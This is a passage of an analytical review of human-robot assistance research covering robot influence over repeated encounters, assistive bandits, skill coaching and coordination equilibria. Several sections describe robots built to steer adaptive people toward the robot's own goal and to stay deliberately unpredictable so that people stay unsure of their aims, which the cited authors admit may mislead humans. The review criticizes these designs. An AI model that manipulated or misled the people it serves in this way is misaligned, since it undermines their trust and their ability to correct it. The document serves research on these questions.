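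Sixty people from a university campus took part. The robot that expected piecemeal learning earned 42 percent more than the other robot when neither could observe whether people had learned, and 52 percent more when the experimenter asked people and passed their answers to the robot. The difference between the two robots was significant (p < 0.001), but telling the robot what people had learned made no significant difference.

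In the unobserved condition, six of the ten people who first saw the robot reach for the nearest bottle did not empty the far one in the second round. Of the eleven who had seen it try to take both, 73 percent emptied the far bottle in the next round, compared with 90 percent in the model, and all of them had worked it out by the third round. Three of the eleven had emptied the bottle before seeing any failure, and said they did so because there was time.

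This is good evidence that people learn about the particular thing they have seen, but weaker evidence that deliberate failure is the best policy, because the comparison was with a robot that badly overestimated what people would learn. The experiment didn't include a robot that assumed no learning, which would have done nothing and earned 6 points over three rounds. The model predicts that teaching earns more. In simulations with random payoffs, teaching's advantage over the robot that expected complete learning also shrank as the number of rounds grew, since people eventually learned everything that mattered.

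### Who knows what is best

In CIRL, the person knows what is worth doing and the robot has to learn it from her. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that their game reverses these roles, because the robot knows the payoffs and the person learns them. When the robot fails deliberately, it gives up reward to teach, as the person in CIRL does when she chooses to make one paperclip and one staple.

The person in this game is a less sophisticated learner than the robot in CIRL, though. The CIRL robot infers why the person chose an action, but the person in this game learns only from what happens and doesn't treat the robot's choice as evidence of what it knows. If she knew that the robot was well informed, its reaching for the heavy bottle might suggest to her that she could succeed.

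The reversal can mean two things. The person may share the robot's goal and know what she enjoys or values, but lack a fact about the robot, such as how much its motors can lift. Or the robot may have a goal that she doesn't share. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that guides people as an "equal partner" and maximizes its own reward function rather than the person's. That is no longer an assistance game, because the two don't share a reward. In the hallway, the robot's preferred side was the one the participant had also picked.

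Guiding people assumes that the robot's objective is correct. Nikolaidis and colleagues support this assumption by citing security games, in which experts have specified the payoffs with good results. The assumption seems fair for torque limits, which an engineer can check. For less certain cases, the bounded-memory papers rely on the robot trying to persuade people but complying with those who insist, which keeps their trust.

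This protects people who insist, at least most of the time, but not those who adapt. If the researchers had been wrong about which way to turn the table, the adaptive robot would have brought 57 percent of people to the worse goal, compared with 26 percent for the robot that learned their preference. In the repeated table study, people were more likely to adapt if they trusted the robot at the start and doubted their own ability, so a mistaken robot would mislead the people who depend on it most. High trust ratings afterwards don't show that the robot deserved trust, because participants couldn't tell whether it did.

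In an assistance game, a person's resistance is evidence about θ, the person's objective. In the bounded-memory model, resistance can only lower the robot's estimate of α, the person's adaptability, so the robot treats every objection as stubbornness and can't find out whether the person is right. A robot that was uncertain about both θ and α would have to consider that someone who insists may know something it doesn't.

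People might catch the robot's mistakes if it explained what it was doing. Nikolaidis and colleagues let the robot in the table task speak, and tested it online with 151 people. When the robot was silent, 60 percent of people adapted to it. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79 percent did, which wasn't a significant increase. When it could tell people which way to turn the table, everyone adapted. Trust in the robot that gave orders was equivalent to trust in the silent one, but the researchers couldn't show this for the robot that claimed to know the best way, and several participants doubted its claim. In a follow-up with 52 more people, leaving out "I think" made no significant difference.

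People questioned a robot that claimed to be right and obeyed one that just told them what to do, though neither robot gave them a reason they could check. The researchers suggest that a robot should show people why its way is better, or at least tell them that it can't see the door.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach and leaves the choice of goal to the person. The robot tracks several sequences of actions she might be following and checks how plausible each one is, so that it can detect when she has changed her goal and adapt. This avoids steering her towards a goal she doesn't want, but it won't help her if she has chosen a bottle that the robot can't lift.

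## Does a person's response to a robot stay the same over repeated meetings?

In the models of adaptability, a person can change what she does during a task, but the rule by which she changes stays fixed. The hallway experiment gave some reason to doubt that the rule is fixed, because people who had seen the robot give way over the table were less willing to give way to it later. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption more directly in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* by having the same people meet the same simulated car 36 times.

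### Thirty-six meetings with one car

Participants drove on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, 12 times each. They earned points for covering ground and lost points for crashing or leaving the road. The autonomous car was rewarded for slowing them down without a crash. If $v$ is the person's speed, the rewards at each moment were

$$r^R = -v - 10\,[\text{crash}], \qquad r^H = v - 10\,[\text{off road}] - 100\,[\text{crash}],$$

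where a bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

The car chose its path by solving a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, assuming that the person would see the whole path in advance and make her best response. It treated each encounter as a new game, so its planning did not account for what she had learned from earlier ones.

Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose to yield or pass. They passed more often in the last encounter than in the first (p < .001). The paper gives only test statistics, but for a yes-or-no choice it is possible to work back to the counts, assuming the standard form of the test:

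| Setting (45 people each) | Yielded first time, passed last time | Passed first time, yielded last time |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | 0 |
| Intersection | 20 | 2 |
| Roundabout | 8 | 4 |

The change at the roundabout is not significant. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so any later improvement was unlikely to come from better general driving skill. In all three settings they drove farther in the last encounter than in the first. The average gain was about 0.8 times its standard deviation on the highway, 1.0 at the intersection and 1.8 at the roundabout. These are large effects, though from a small group. Sagheb and colleagues conclude that the online participants learned to ignore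 the car's manoeuvres and the drivers learned to anticipate and avoid them.

The car planned the same way throughout, so this is good evidence that a person's response can change even when the robot doesn't. However, the tests compare only the first encounter with the last, so they don't show whether people had settled into a new response or were still changing.

Thirty-six short encounters are also weak evidence of how a person would respond to a robot over months of living with it. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies of robots in public places look at isolated encounters or pool results from different people, and that few follow the same individuals. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks, and warns that early behaviour often differs substantially from stable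 use.

### A person whose rules change

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, blame the car's failure on its fixed model of the person. They propose a model with two hidden quantities. The first is her latent strategy $z$, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The second, $\phi$, stands for the rules by which she changes that strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges, speed up otherwise". Both can change over time:

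$$a^H = \pi^H(s,z), \qquad z' = g_s(s,a^R,a^H,z,\phi), \qquad \phi' = g_l(s,a^R,a^H,\phi).$$

The function $g_s$ describes a person's immediate reaction to the robot, and $g_l$ describes how repeated experience changes that reaction. A driver may slow down the first few times a car cuts in, then start to accelerate as soon as she sees it coming.

The robot can see the positions of the cars but not $z$ or $\phi$. It keeps a belief about both, updates it after each of the human's actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward over all future encounters. This is again a single-agent planning problem with a partly hidden state.

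A made-up example shows why the robot might hold back. Suppose a car will meet the same driver ten times. It scores 1 if it forces its way in and 0.6 if it waits for a gap. Each time it forces its way in, there is a 20 percent chance that she will block it in every later encounter, where it will score 0. Always waiting scores 6. The best plan is to wait in the first seven encounters and force its way in during the last three, which scores about 6.6 on average. A robot that assumed her response was fixed would force its way in every time, expecting to score 10 but averaging about 4.5.

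Sagheb and colleagues show that two earlier families of methods follow from this model if one simplifies it:

- To get a leader-follower game, let the person see the robot's planned path, make that path her $z$, and leave out $\phi$. Nothing is then hidden from the robot, and it can plan against her best reply.
- To get the methods that learn a latent strategy, keep $z$ hidden but hold $\phi$ constant. The robot also acts as if it will know the hidden state at the next step, so it never does anything just to find out more about her.

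The bounded-memory model fits the same pattern, with the person's current mode as $z$ and her adaptability α as a $\phi$ that never changes.

The new model still fixes $g_l$, the rule by which the person's rules change. In one simulation, the driver stopped reacting to the robot car and began to assert herself if it had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash she went back to reacting. Over 100 encounters, the robot car slowed her more than the leader-follower car did, with fewer crashes. It had to infer which role she was in, but its model already contained the right two roles, and a designer can't count on knowing the possible roles for real people.

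### Learning the strategy from experience

A robot might instead learn what the strategies are. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, developed a method called LILI that does this without a model of the person. It assumes that her strategy stays constant during an encounter and changes afterwards by a stable rule:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i),$$

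where $\tau^i$ is the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards in encounter $i$. One neural network turns this record into a prediction of the next strategy. A second network has to use that prediction to reconstruct what happens to the robot in the next encounter, which forces the prediction to contain something useful about the other player. The robot then learns to maximize its reward over many encounters, so it may accept a worse result now if that will lead the other player to a strategy it can exploit.

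In air hockey, the robot learned to block shots from a second robot, which always aimed away from the spot where the first had last blocked. The first robot stopped 91 percent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. It received a bonus for blocking on the left, and it drew 41 percent of the shots to that side.

There is much less evidence from people. One expert, following the same rule as the robot striker, took 40 shots at each of two robots. The robot using a version of LILI that didn't try to influence the opponent blocked 29, and the one using ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full method with people, but it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and failed when people's shots were imprecise.

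LILI models everyone as following the same rule. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method, RILI, infers what kind of rule a person is using from her last few strategies. One person might copy the robot's last choice, for example, while another avoids it. RILI allows a person to switch from one kind of rule to another, but treats the switch as random. Unlike the 2025 model, it therefore can't predict that the robot's own behaviour will cause her to switch.

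Twenty-two people played a virtual game of tag against robots using two learning methods, RILI and LILI. In each round, the person hid somewhere on a circle, the robot tried to reach the hiding place without seeing it, and the person then saw the robot's final position. Both robots started with no experience and kept learning as one person replaced another, for 15,000 rounds per method. RILI caught people 37 percent more often than LILI (p < .001). Towards the end, people also hid more often in the half of the circle nearer to RILI's starting point, which suggests that RILI had some influence on them.

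This is better evidence than the air hockey game that a robot can keep up with people who change their tactics, but it took about 680 rounds per person. Parekh and Losey also limited people to moving a quarter of the way round the circle at a time, because in early trials everyone went to the point opposite the robot.

In the second study, the robot first practised with simulated people and then had only 30 rounds with each real person. A person and a robot arm each chose one of five coloured blocks for their towers. The robot couldn't see which block the person chose, and its reward was higher the closer it reached to that block. RILI matched the person's choice more often than LILI with 10 of the 11 participants (p < .001). LILI reached for the middle block 87 percent of the time, a safe choice for a robot that can't predict the person.

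Participants in the tower study were told to keep to one pattern throughout, so the study tests whether the robot can identify a fixed rule, not whether it can follow a changing one. The one participant who did worse with RILI had used a different pattern with each robot, and RILI's training hadn't included the pattern used with it. LILI did best with two people who copied the robot's last choice. It kept choosing the middle block and they came to choose it too, so the coordination in those pairs came from the people.

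### Keeping people guessing

The 2022 paper has a simpler remedy for fading influence, which is to make the robot harder to predict. Sagheb and colleagues tried adding noise to its movements, rewarding it for taking unfamiliar paths, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure about its aims. The reward for the last of these is

$$R^R + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(b^{i+1}),$$

where $b^{i+1}$ is the person's belief, at the next encounter, about how much the robot cares about avoiding a collision, and λ sets how much her uncertainty is worth. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures that uncertainty. With two possibilities, it is 1 bit if she thinks them equally likely, 0.47 bits if she is 90 percent sure, and 0 if she is certain. They acknowledge that such a robot may "mislead humans", whereas designers usually try to make a robot's intentions clear.

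In one experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower while a drone kept crossing their path. Each person met two drones 25 times each. The leader-follower drone always backed off when the person came within a set distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one. It spent less time reversing than the leader-follower drone (p < .001), and the difference was about 0.7 times its standard deviation from one encounter to the next.

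This is weaker evidence about people's learning than it seems. The leader-follower drone reversed more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = .09). A drone that sometimes waits longer before backing off may spend less time reversing even if people treat it the same way. The 2025 paper presents the same experiment as a test of a simplified version of its new model, so it isn't a replication.

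The new evidence in the 2025 paper comes from 20 people in a driving simulator. They met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, or 180 encounters per person. One car used the leader-follower plan, one added random noise to that plan, and one planned with the full model of $z$ and $\phi$. In both settings, people made less progress against the car with the full model than against either of the others (p < .001).

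The choice of car explained about 14 percent of the variation in progress on the highway and 4 percent at the intersection, as measured by partial eta squared, an effect size that can be calculated from the reported tests. The tests probably overstate how certain the result is, because they treat repeated encounters with the same 20 people as independent. They also compare averages over all the encounters, so they give stronger support to the claim that the third car slowed people more overall than to the claim that its influence didn't fade. For the second claim, Sagheb and colleagues rely mainly on graphs and examples.

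Adding noise to the steering was not enough to preserve the car's influence. The noisy car wobbled as it merged, but it still merged, so people could plan around it. They rated the third car, which had no added steering noise, as harder to predict than the noisy one (p < .001).

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, measured what people think of being kept guessing. Thirty people in a simulator met each of three merging cars 20 times. One car was transparent and accommodating, one was unpredictable and assertive, and one switched between the two. It became assertive when fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges had succeeded, or when it inferred that the driver expected it to yield. These are the median ratings out of 7:

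| Car | Comfort | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 |
| Switching | 4 | 3 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

Drivers made the most progress against the transparent car, and they made more as they learned to exploit it. The switching car limited their progress more than the transparent one did (p < 0.01) and about as much as the unpredictable one. They trusted the switching car more than the unpredictable one (p = 0.0128), but found it less comfortable and harder to anticipate than the transparent one.

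We can't tell from the human data whether the transparent car did badly because people could predict it or because they could predict it would give way. Mun and colleagues simulated a car that was predictable but assertive, and it did as badly as the transparent one. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure of the car and aggressive when sure of it, so the result largely followed from that assumption. In the table-carrying task, everyone came to adopt the direction of a fixed, entirely predictable robot, because they couldn't finish without it. A car that has to brake to avoid a crash can't refuse to yield in the same way, and drivers can learn that it will brake.

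### Teaching needs a robot that people can predict

If the two rewards in the driving studies are added together, the person's speed cancels out, leaving only penalties for crashing and for leaving the road. Drivers who learned to get past the car were doing better at their own task. We therefore can't learn from these studies whether an equilibrium would hold between a person and a robot that share a reward. The studies do test whether a person will respond to the same robot tomorrow as she did today. Many assistants for shared goals also rely on the person's response staying the same.

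The drivers scored higher as they learned, so they may have been moving towards a best response. Equilibrium may therefore still describe where people end up, but an equilibrium partner would play a best response from the start, and the drivers didn't.

When a person and a robot share a goal, a person who learns to predict the robot can use that knowledge to help it, for example by learning the code in the block-building task. Her response changes, as the drivers' did, but here the change helps both of them, provided the robot detects it. Whether two such learners settle on a good pair of policies is a separate problem.

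Making the robot unpredictable would undermine this kind of learning. In the two-move kitchen, suppose that bread stands for a sandwich and meat for soup, and that the person believes the robot will follow the code with probability $q$ and otherwise cook the other dish. The right ingredient gets her the meal she wants with probability $q$, and the wrong one with probability $1-q$. The advantage of giving the right signal is therefore

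$$q-(1-q) = 2q-1.$$

At $q = 0.9$, the right signal raises her chance of getting the right meal by 80 percentage points. At $q = 1/2$, the signal makes no difference, so she has no reason to teach. Her uncertainty about the robot's reply is also greatest at $q = 1/2$, so a robot rewarded for keeping her uncertain would get the most reward by making her teaching useless.

A robot in an assistance game gains nothing from being unpredictable. The coordinator's planning problem always has an optimal solution without randomness, so some optimal pair of policies is fully predictable to both parties. Unpredictability helps only when the robot has a goal that the person would otherwise keep it from achieving.

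Many robots will be in both situations with the same person. Mun and colleagues give the example of an assistive robot that moves around a household. It needs people to let it through a doorway and to show it how they like things done. If people carry their expectations from one task to another, a robot that behaves unpredictably in the doorway could make someone less inclined to teach it in the kitchen. None of these experiments tested this, because participants weren't asked to show the robot what they wanted.

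## What if the person is still learning what is worth having?

In CIRL the person knows θ before her first move. Even Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who let θ change between rounds, assume that she knows its current value whenever she acts. But people often learn how much they like something only by trying it. Someone arranging a desk with a robot's help may move the lamp five times to see where it works best, and a robot that treats each position as her preference will be wrong about most of them.

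*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person already knows what is worth having. Both the person and the robot lack facts about the person's rewards, whereas the person in the bottle-clearing experiment lacked facts about the robot.

### A slot machine with two players

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial. A player faces $N$ slot-machine arms, each with its own fixed average payoff, and has to find the best one while earning as much as possible along the way. In the assistive version, θ describes the payoffs of the arms, and neither the person nor the robot knows it. Each round has three steps:

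1. The person asks for an arm, $h_t$, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot pulls an arm, $a_t$, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

The person and the robot both want to keep the regret low. If $\mu_k$ is the average payoff of arm $k$, $\mu^*$ is the highest average, and $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$. The payoffs stay fixed, so the robot can change what the person knows about her rewards but not the rewards themselves.

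Chan and colleagues call this arrangement teleoperation and study two others. In turn-taking, the person and the robot alternate pulling arms, and neither can override the other. In the preemptive version, the robot decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let her pull one, so it sees her choice only if it gives up its own turn. They also define an inverse bandit, in which the robot just watches and tries to work out θ.

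### When can the robot help?

Helping someone who already knows what she likes is easy. If she asks for the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm she has asked for most. With two arms, if she asks for the better one 90 percent of the time, Chan and colleagues' first proposition implies that the robot makes at most 2.5 wrong pulls on average, however long the game lasts. An ordinary bandit player has no such limit, because its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

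The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Suppose she knows the reward from one arm but has to learn about the other, and always asks for whichever looks better so far. If the new arm gives low rewards at first, she goes back to asking for the familiar one. Once the robot pulls the familiar arm too, she gets no more evidence about the new one, and the robot takes each further request as more evidence that she prefers the familiar arm. This happens with positive probability, and the mistake doesn't average out over time as ordinary noise would, so the average regret per round doesn't fall to zero.

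The robot can solve this by exploring on the person's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that this works if the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far. The robot never stops making scheduled pulls of every arm, but it makes them less and less often. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm she has requested most. Her averages then converge to the true values, so her most frequent request becomes the best arm. The scheduled pulls take up a shrinking share of the rounds, and the average regret goes to zero.

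They also give a necessary condition. If the robot pulls a wrong arm at time $t$ with probability at most $f(t)$, then

$$I(j^*;\,h_1,\dots,h_t)\;\ge\;(1-f(t))\log_2 N-1,$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that her requests carry about which arm $j^*$ is best. The proof treats the robot as someone guessing the best arm from her requests and applies Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be for a given amount of information. With four arms and an error rate of 5 percent, her requests must carry at least 0.9 bits. She knows about the arms only through the rewards she has seen, so her requests must also carry at least that much information about those rewards.

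### A poor player who is easy to help

The robot therefore depends on how much her choices reveal, which is different from how good they are. We can see the difference by comparing two ways of playing two arms, one that gives 1 point 80 percent of the time and one that gives 1 point 40 percent of the time.

The first person repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. Alone, she switches after 20 percent of her pulls on the better arm and 60 percent of her pulls on the worse one, so in the long run a quarter of her pulls are on the worse arm. She never improves, because she forgets everything before the last pull.

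The second person uses Thompson sampling, which means she chooses each arm with the probability that it is the better one, given everything she has seen. When she acts alone, she chooses the worse arm less and less often.

Now suppose each person has made one pull, of arm A, and starts with no idea what either arm pays. The first will ask for A again if it paid and for B if it didn't, so the robot can read the reward off her request, which carries a full bit of information about it. The second will ask for A again with probability 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss. Her request carries only

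$$1-H(\tfrac13)\approx 0.08 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. Her later requests will reveal more about that first reward, but the robot has to disentangle it from all the others.

With the first person, the robot effectively sees every reward. It can run the best known bandit algorithm instead of doing what she asks, and Chan and colleagues prove that the pair then does as well as the best possible single player. With the second, the robot can always match her performance by doing what she asks, but it has less information to help it do better.

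The first person passes on information without meaning to teach. She loses little by doing this because the robot can override her. In the turn-taking and preemptive versions, her bad choices affect the pair's results, and Chan and colleagues found her rule less attractive there.

### Simulated learners

They tested this with four arms and 50 rounds, training a neural network to assist each of several simulated people. The win-stay, lose-shift player had a regret of about 7 alone and 3.5 with help. A player using the Gittins index, which is optimal for a closely related problem, had a regret of 3.2 alone and about 3.9 with help. A perfect assistant would not have interfered with the Gittins player, so the increase in regret comes from imperfect training. Across 12 learning rules, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five requests carried more information about the best arm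 (r = −0.82).

These assistants had trained with the right model of the person. The table shows how many points they added over 50 rounds, and how many assistants with other models added:

| How the person learns | Right model | Model of a greedy learner | Worst wrong learning model | Model of a person who already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −2.20 | −3.95 |
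| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | −1.19 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew her rewards usually left her worse off than having no robot, and one that assumed the wrong way of learning could do the same. The robot trained with a greedy learner was the safest choice because it helped everyone except the Gittins player, who needed little help.

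The "upper credible limit" rule is the only one of the five built to describe people, so it deserves the most attention. It comes from *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013), which collected data from 417 people online. A player following the rule favours arms that might be good, but chooses with some randomness. Five of the six assistants helped this player, including the one that assumed she already knew her rewards. A wrong model may therefore do less harm with real people than the full table suggests, but Chan and colleagues didn't test any people.

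Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who is too cautious, helped by a robot that sees the type of each outcome but not its value to her. The robot corrected for her caution. In settings that rewarded risk, the pair scored 84.1 points, compared with 82.0 for her alone, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.058). They scored slightly less than she did alone where caution was rewarded. The model also assumes that her caution is a mistake, though some people prefer the safe option.

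### Letting her gain experience first

A robot may not need to know the person's exact learning rule. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that recommends one kind of item at a time and observes only whether the user accepts it. The user keeps a range of plausible values for each kind, and rejects a recommended item only if the whole range for its kind lies below the range for another.

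Her early rejections are unreliable because she may just have been unlucky. With the standard form of these ranges, the chance that they mislead her is roughly inversely proportional to the number of items she has accepted. To be wrong with probability at most δ, a system therefore has to give her on the order of 1/δ items before relying on her rejections. Cutting the permitted error from 10 percent to 0.1 percent takes about a hundred times as much experience, and Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this scaling without seeing her rewards. A system that saw them would need only about three times as much experience.

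*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a system that offers a user two items in each round and sees which one she picks. The system's regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, where γ, between 0 and 1/2, is larger for users who learn slowly or explore erratically. If the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the bound grows tenfold at γ = 0 and about 32-fold at γ = 1/4. As γ approaches 1/2, the user stops converging on her own preferences, and the system can't learn them either. The algorithm needs only a limit on how wrong she can be for a given amount of experience, and it shows her unfamiliar items to make her later choices more reliable.

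In the preemptive game, Chan and colleagues' assistants learned the same approach without being programmed to use it. They pulled arms evenly at first to give the person experience, then let her choose for a while to see what she had learned, and pulled the arm they judged best in the remaining rounds. Assistants that assumed she already knew her rewards skipped the first stage.

### People and slot machines

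In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play games with 30 pulls on six slot machines. Each person played alone and with each of four algorithms. With an algorithm, the person said which machine she wanted, saw the algorithm's suggestion, and then chose freely. The algorithms could see the rewards, so the experiment tested how help affects a learner, not whether a robot can infer her rewards.

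The algorithm that did best alone didn't always make the best partner. Two versions of an algorithm called UCB had average regrets of 23 and 22 alone, but people paired with the second had 6 points less regret than people paired with the first. A mostly greedy algorithm had a regret of 36 alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the first version of UCB.

People switched to the suggested machine on only about 4 percent of pulls, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions had a delayed effect. People playing alone took 5.4 pulls on average to try what the second version of UCB would have suggested, while people who saw its suggestions took fewer than two. A robot that measured its influence by whether the person accepted each suggestion would miss most of it.

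People also seemed to do better with algorithms that explored the way they did. Twenty-one people tried every option and then stopped exploring, and 57 percent of them got their best score with the second version of UCB. The other 31 kept exploring throughout, and only 16 percent of them did best with that algorithm, while 39 percent did best with the greedy one. The pattern is suggestive, but Pandya and colleagues sorted people into the two groups by hand, and which of four short games gives a person their best score depends a good deal on luck.

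### Finishing the task or building the skill

A person may also know exactly what she wants and be unable to do it yet. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, model a learner whose skill depends on the help she gets. The coach blends an expert's action $a^*$ with hers,

$$a=\lambda a^*+(1-\lambda)a^H,$$

and chooses λ from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control) at each moment. Her skill $k$ is hidden from the coach. The model treats her as a Boltzmann human who becomes less noisy as $k$ rises.

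The coach affects her skill only through success and failure. If she succeeds with probability $p$, her skill goes up a level with probability

$$p\,\alpha_S(k)+(1-p)\,\alpha_F(k),$$

where $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_F$ are her chances of improving after a success and after a failure. Wang and colleagues assume that beginners learn most from success and that skilled people learn more from their mistakes than beginners do. Suppose help raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9. For a beginner with $\alpha_S=0.3$ and $\alpha_F=0.05$, the chance of improving rises from 15 to 27.5 percent. For a skilled person with $\alpha_S=0.1$ and $\alpha_F=0.2$, it falls from 16 to 11 percent, so the coach should let her struggle. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The full model also lets skill slip back.

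The learner's reward is how well the task goes with help. The coach's reward, the Value of Independence, is how well she would do from this point on if it withdrew:

$$r^C(s,k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a^H_t)\;\Big|\;\text{no more help}\Big].$$

Wang and colleagues argue that coaching is not an assistance game, because the two rewards differ. That is true of their model, but a shared reward can also give a robot reason to step back. Suppose a robot can complete a task worth 1 point for a person today. If it leaves the task to her, she succeeds half the time and has a 20 percent chance of learning to do it reliably. Stepping back loses an expected 0.5 points now and adds an expected 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points to each similar task she later does alone, so it is worthwhile if she will do more than five such tasks.

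A robot that plans only for today's task will always take over, and so will one that expects to be there forever. The conflict comes from how far ahead the robot plans and whether the person values being able to do the task herself. The coach's reward assumes that she does, which suits someone who has signed up for flying lessons but not someone who just wants a parcel delivered. In an assistance game, her wish to learn would be part of θ, and the robot would have to find it out.

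Thirty-three people, mostly beginners, learned to steer a simulated racing drone through 12 gates. Each had 15 laps with one of three coaches, and flew two laps alone before and after:

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.5 (p < 0.001) |
| Help fades on a fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.0 (p = 0.027) |
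| Steps in only to prevent failure | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.1 (p = 0.38) |

People clearly improved with the first coach. The evidence that it was better than the other coaches is weaker, because with 11 people per group, none of the direct comparisons reached significance (p between 0.09 and 0.16). No group practised without a coach, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice alone. The final test came directly after training, so we don't know how long the skill lasted.

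### What the robot has to remember

The second conclusion drawn from assistance games is that the robot needs to remember only the state and its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this depends on θ being the only private information. But a person who learns from her own rewards acquires new private information every round.

The preemptive game shows what goes wrong. Suppose the robot knows that one arm gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, but not which is which, and the person knows nothing about either. If the robot lets her choose at the start, her choice is a guess and gives it no information. Suppose it first pulls each arm ten times itself. It has seen no rewards and no choices, so it still gives each arm a probability of 1/2 of being the better one. But if she now picks the arm that has given more rewards, she will be right about 97 percent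 of the time. The robot should therefore let her choose now, even though the world and its belief about θ are the same as at the start.

The difference is in her knowledge, so the robot has to keep a joint belief about θ and what she has learned. Chan and colleagues set up the planning problem this way, with both θ and the person's internal state hidden from the robot. After those 20 pulls there are more than a million possible sequences of wins and losses. If her choices depend only on how often each arm has won, the robot can reduce these to 121 pairs of win totals. The drone coach needs a similar belief about the learner's skill. It estimates her skill at each gate from how quickly she gets through. Every few laps, it has her fly one alone to check those estimates.

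So the robot can still use a belief in place of the full history, if that belief covers the person as well as her goal. But to update the belief, the robot needs a model of how she learns, and the simulated assistants often did harm when that model was wrong.

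## Can a robot and a person who both learn reach a good joint policy?

A robot that relies on a model of how a person learns can do harm if the model is wrong. Letting the robot and the person both learn from experience might seem simpler. They share a reward, so a change that helps one also helps the other.

Suppose a robot and a person take turns changing their policies, and each makes a change only if it raises their shared payoff. If the number of possible policies is finite, the payoff can't keep rising forever, so they eventually reach an equilibrium, though it may be a poor one.

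If they change at the same moment, they may never stop. Two people who meet in a doorway sometimes step to the same side, see that the other side is free, and both step there. A person and a robot with opposite codes for bread and meat can fail in the same way. Suppose that after each failure the person changes sides with probability $p$ and the robot with probability $q$. They get past each other if exactly one of them changes, which happens with probability

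$$p(1-q)+q(1-p).$$

| Person changes | Robot changes | Chance of passing | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | never pass |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Two quick learners do worst here, and a quick one with a stubborn one does best.

A robot might also work out which solution the person has in mind. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied two arms that reach for separate objects on the same table. The robot goes first in one equilibrium and the person goes first in another, and the arms may collide if each expects to go first. The robot gives each equilibrium a weight based on a social norm, which favours the equilibrium in which somebody finishes soonest, and multiplies it by a weight based on how the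 person has moved so far.

Suppose the norm gives "robot first" a weight of 73 percent, but the person's movements make it 80 percent likely that she means to go first. Multiplying the two favours "person first" by about 60 to 40, so the robot waits. With simulated people who were defensive, selfish or norm-following, this robot had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative. This isn't an assistance game, because the two arms have separate goals. The model also treats the person's habits as fixed during the task. Partners in an assistance game don't compete over who goes first, but they can still expect different solutions.

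### Gestures without a meaning

The two-move kitchen has a poor equilibrium in which the person's choice reveals nothing and the robot ignores it. A small signalling game shows when learners can escape a similar equilibrium. A person has two equally likely goals, A and B, and can gesture left or right. The robot sees the gesture and does A or B. They score 1 if the robot does what she wants and 0 otherwise.

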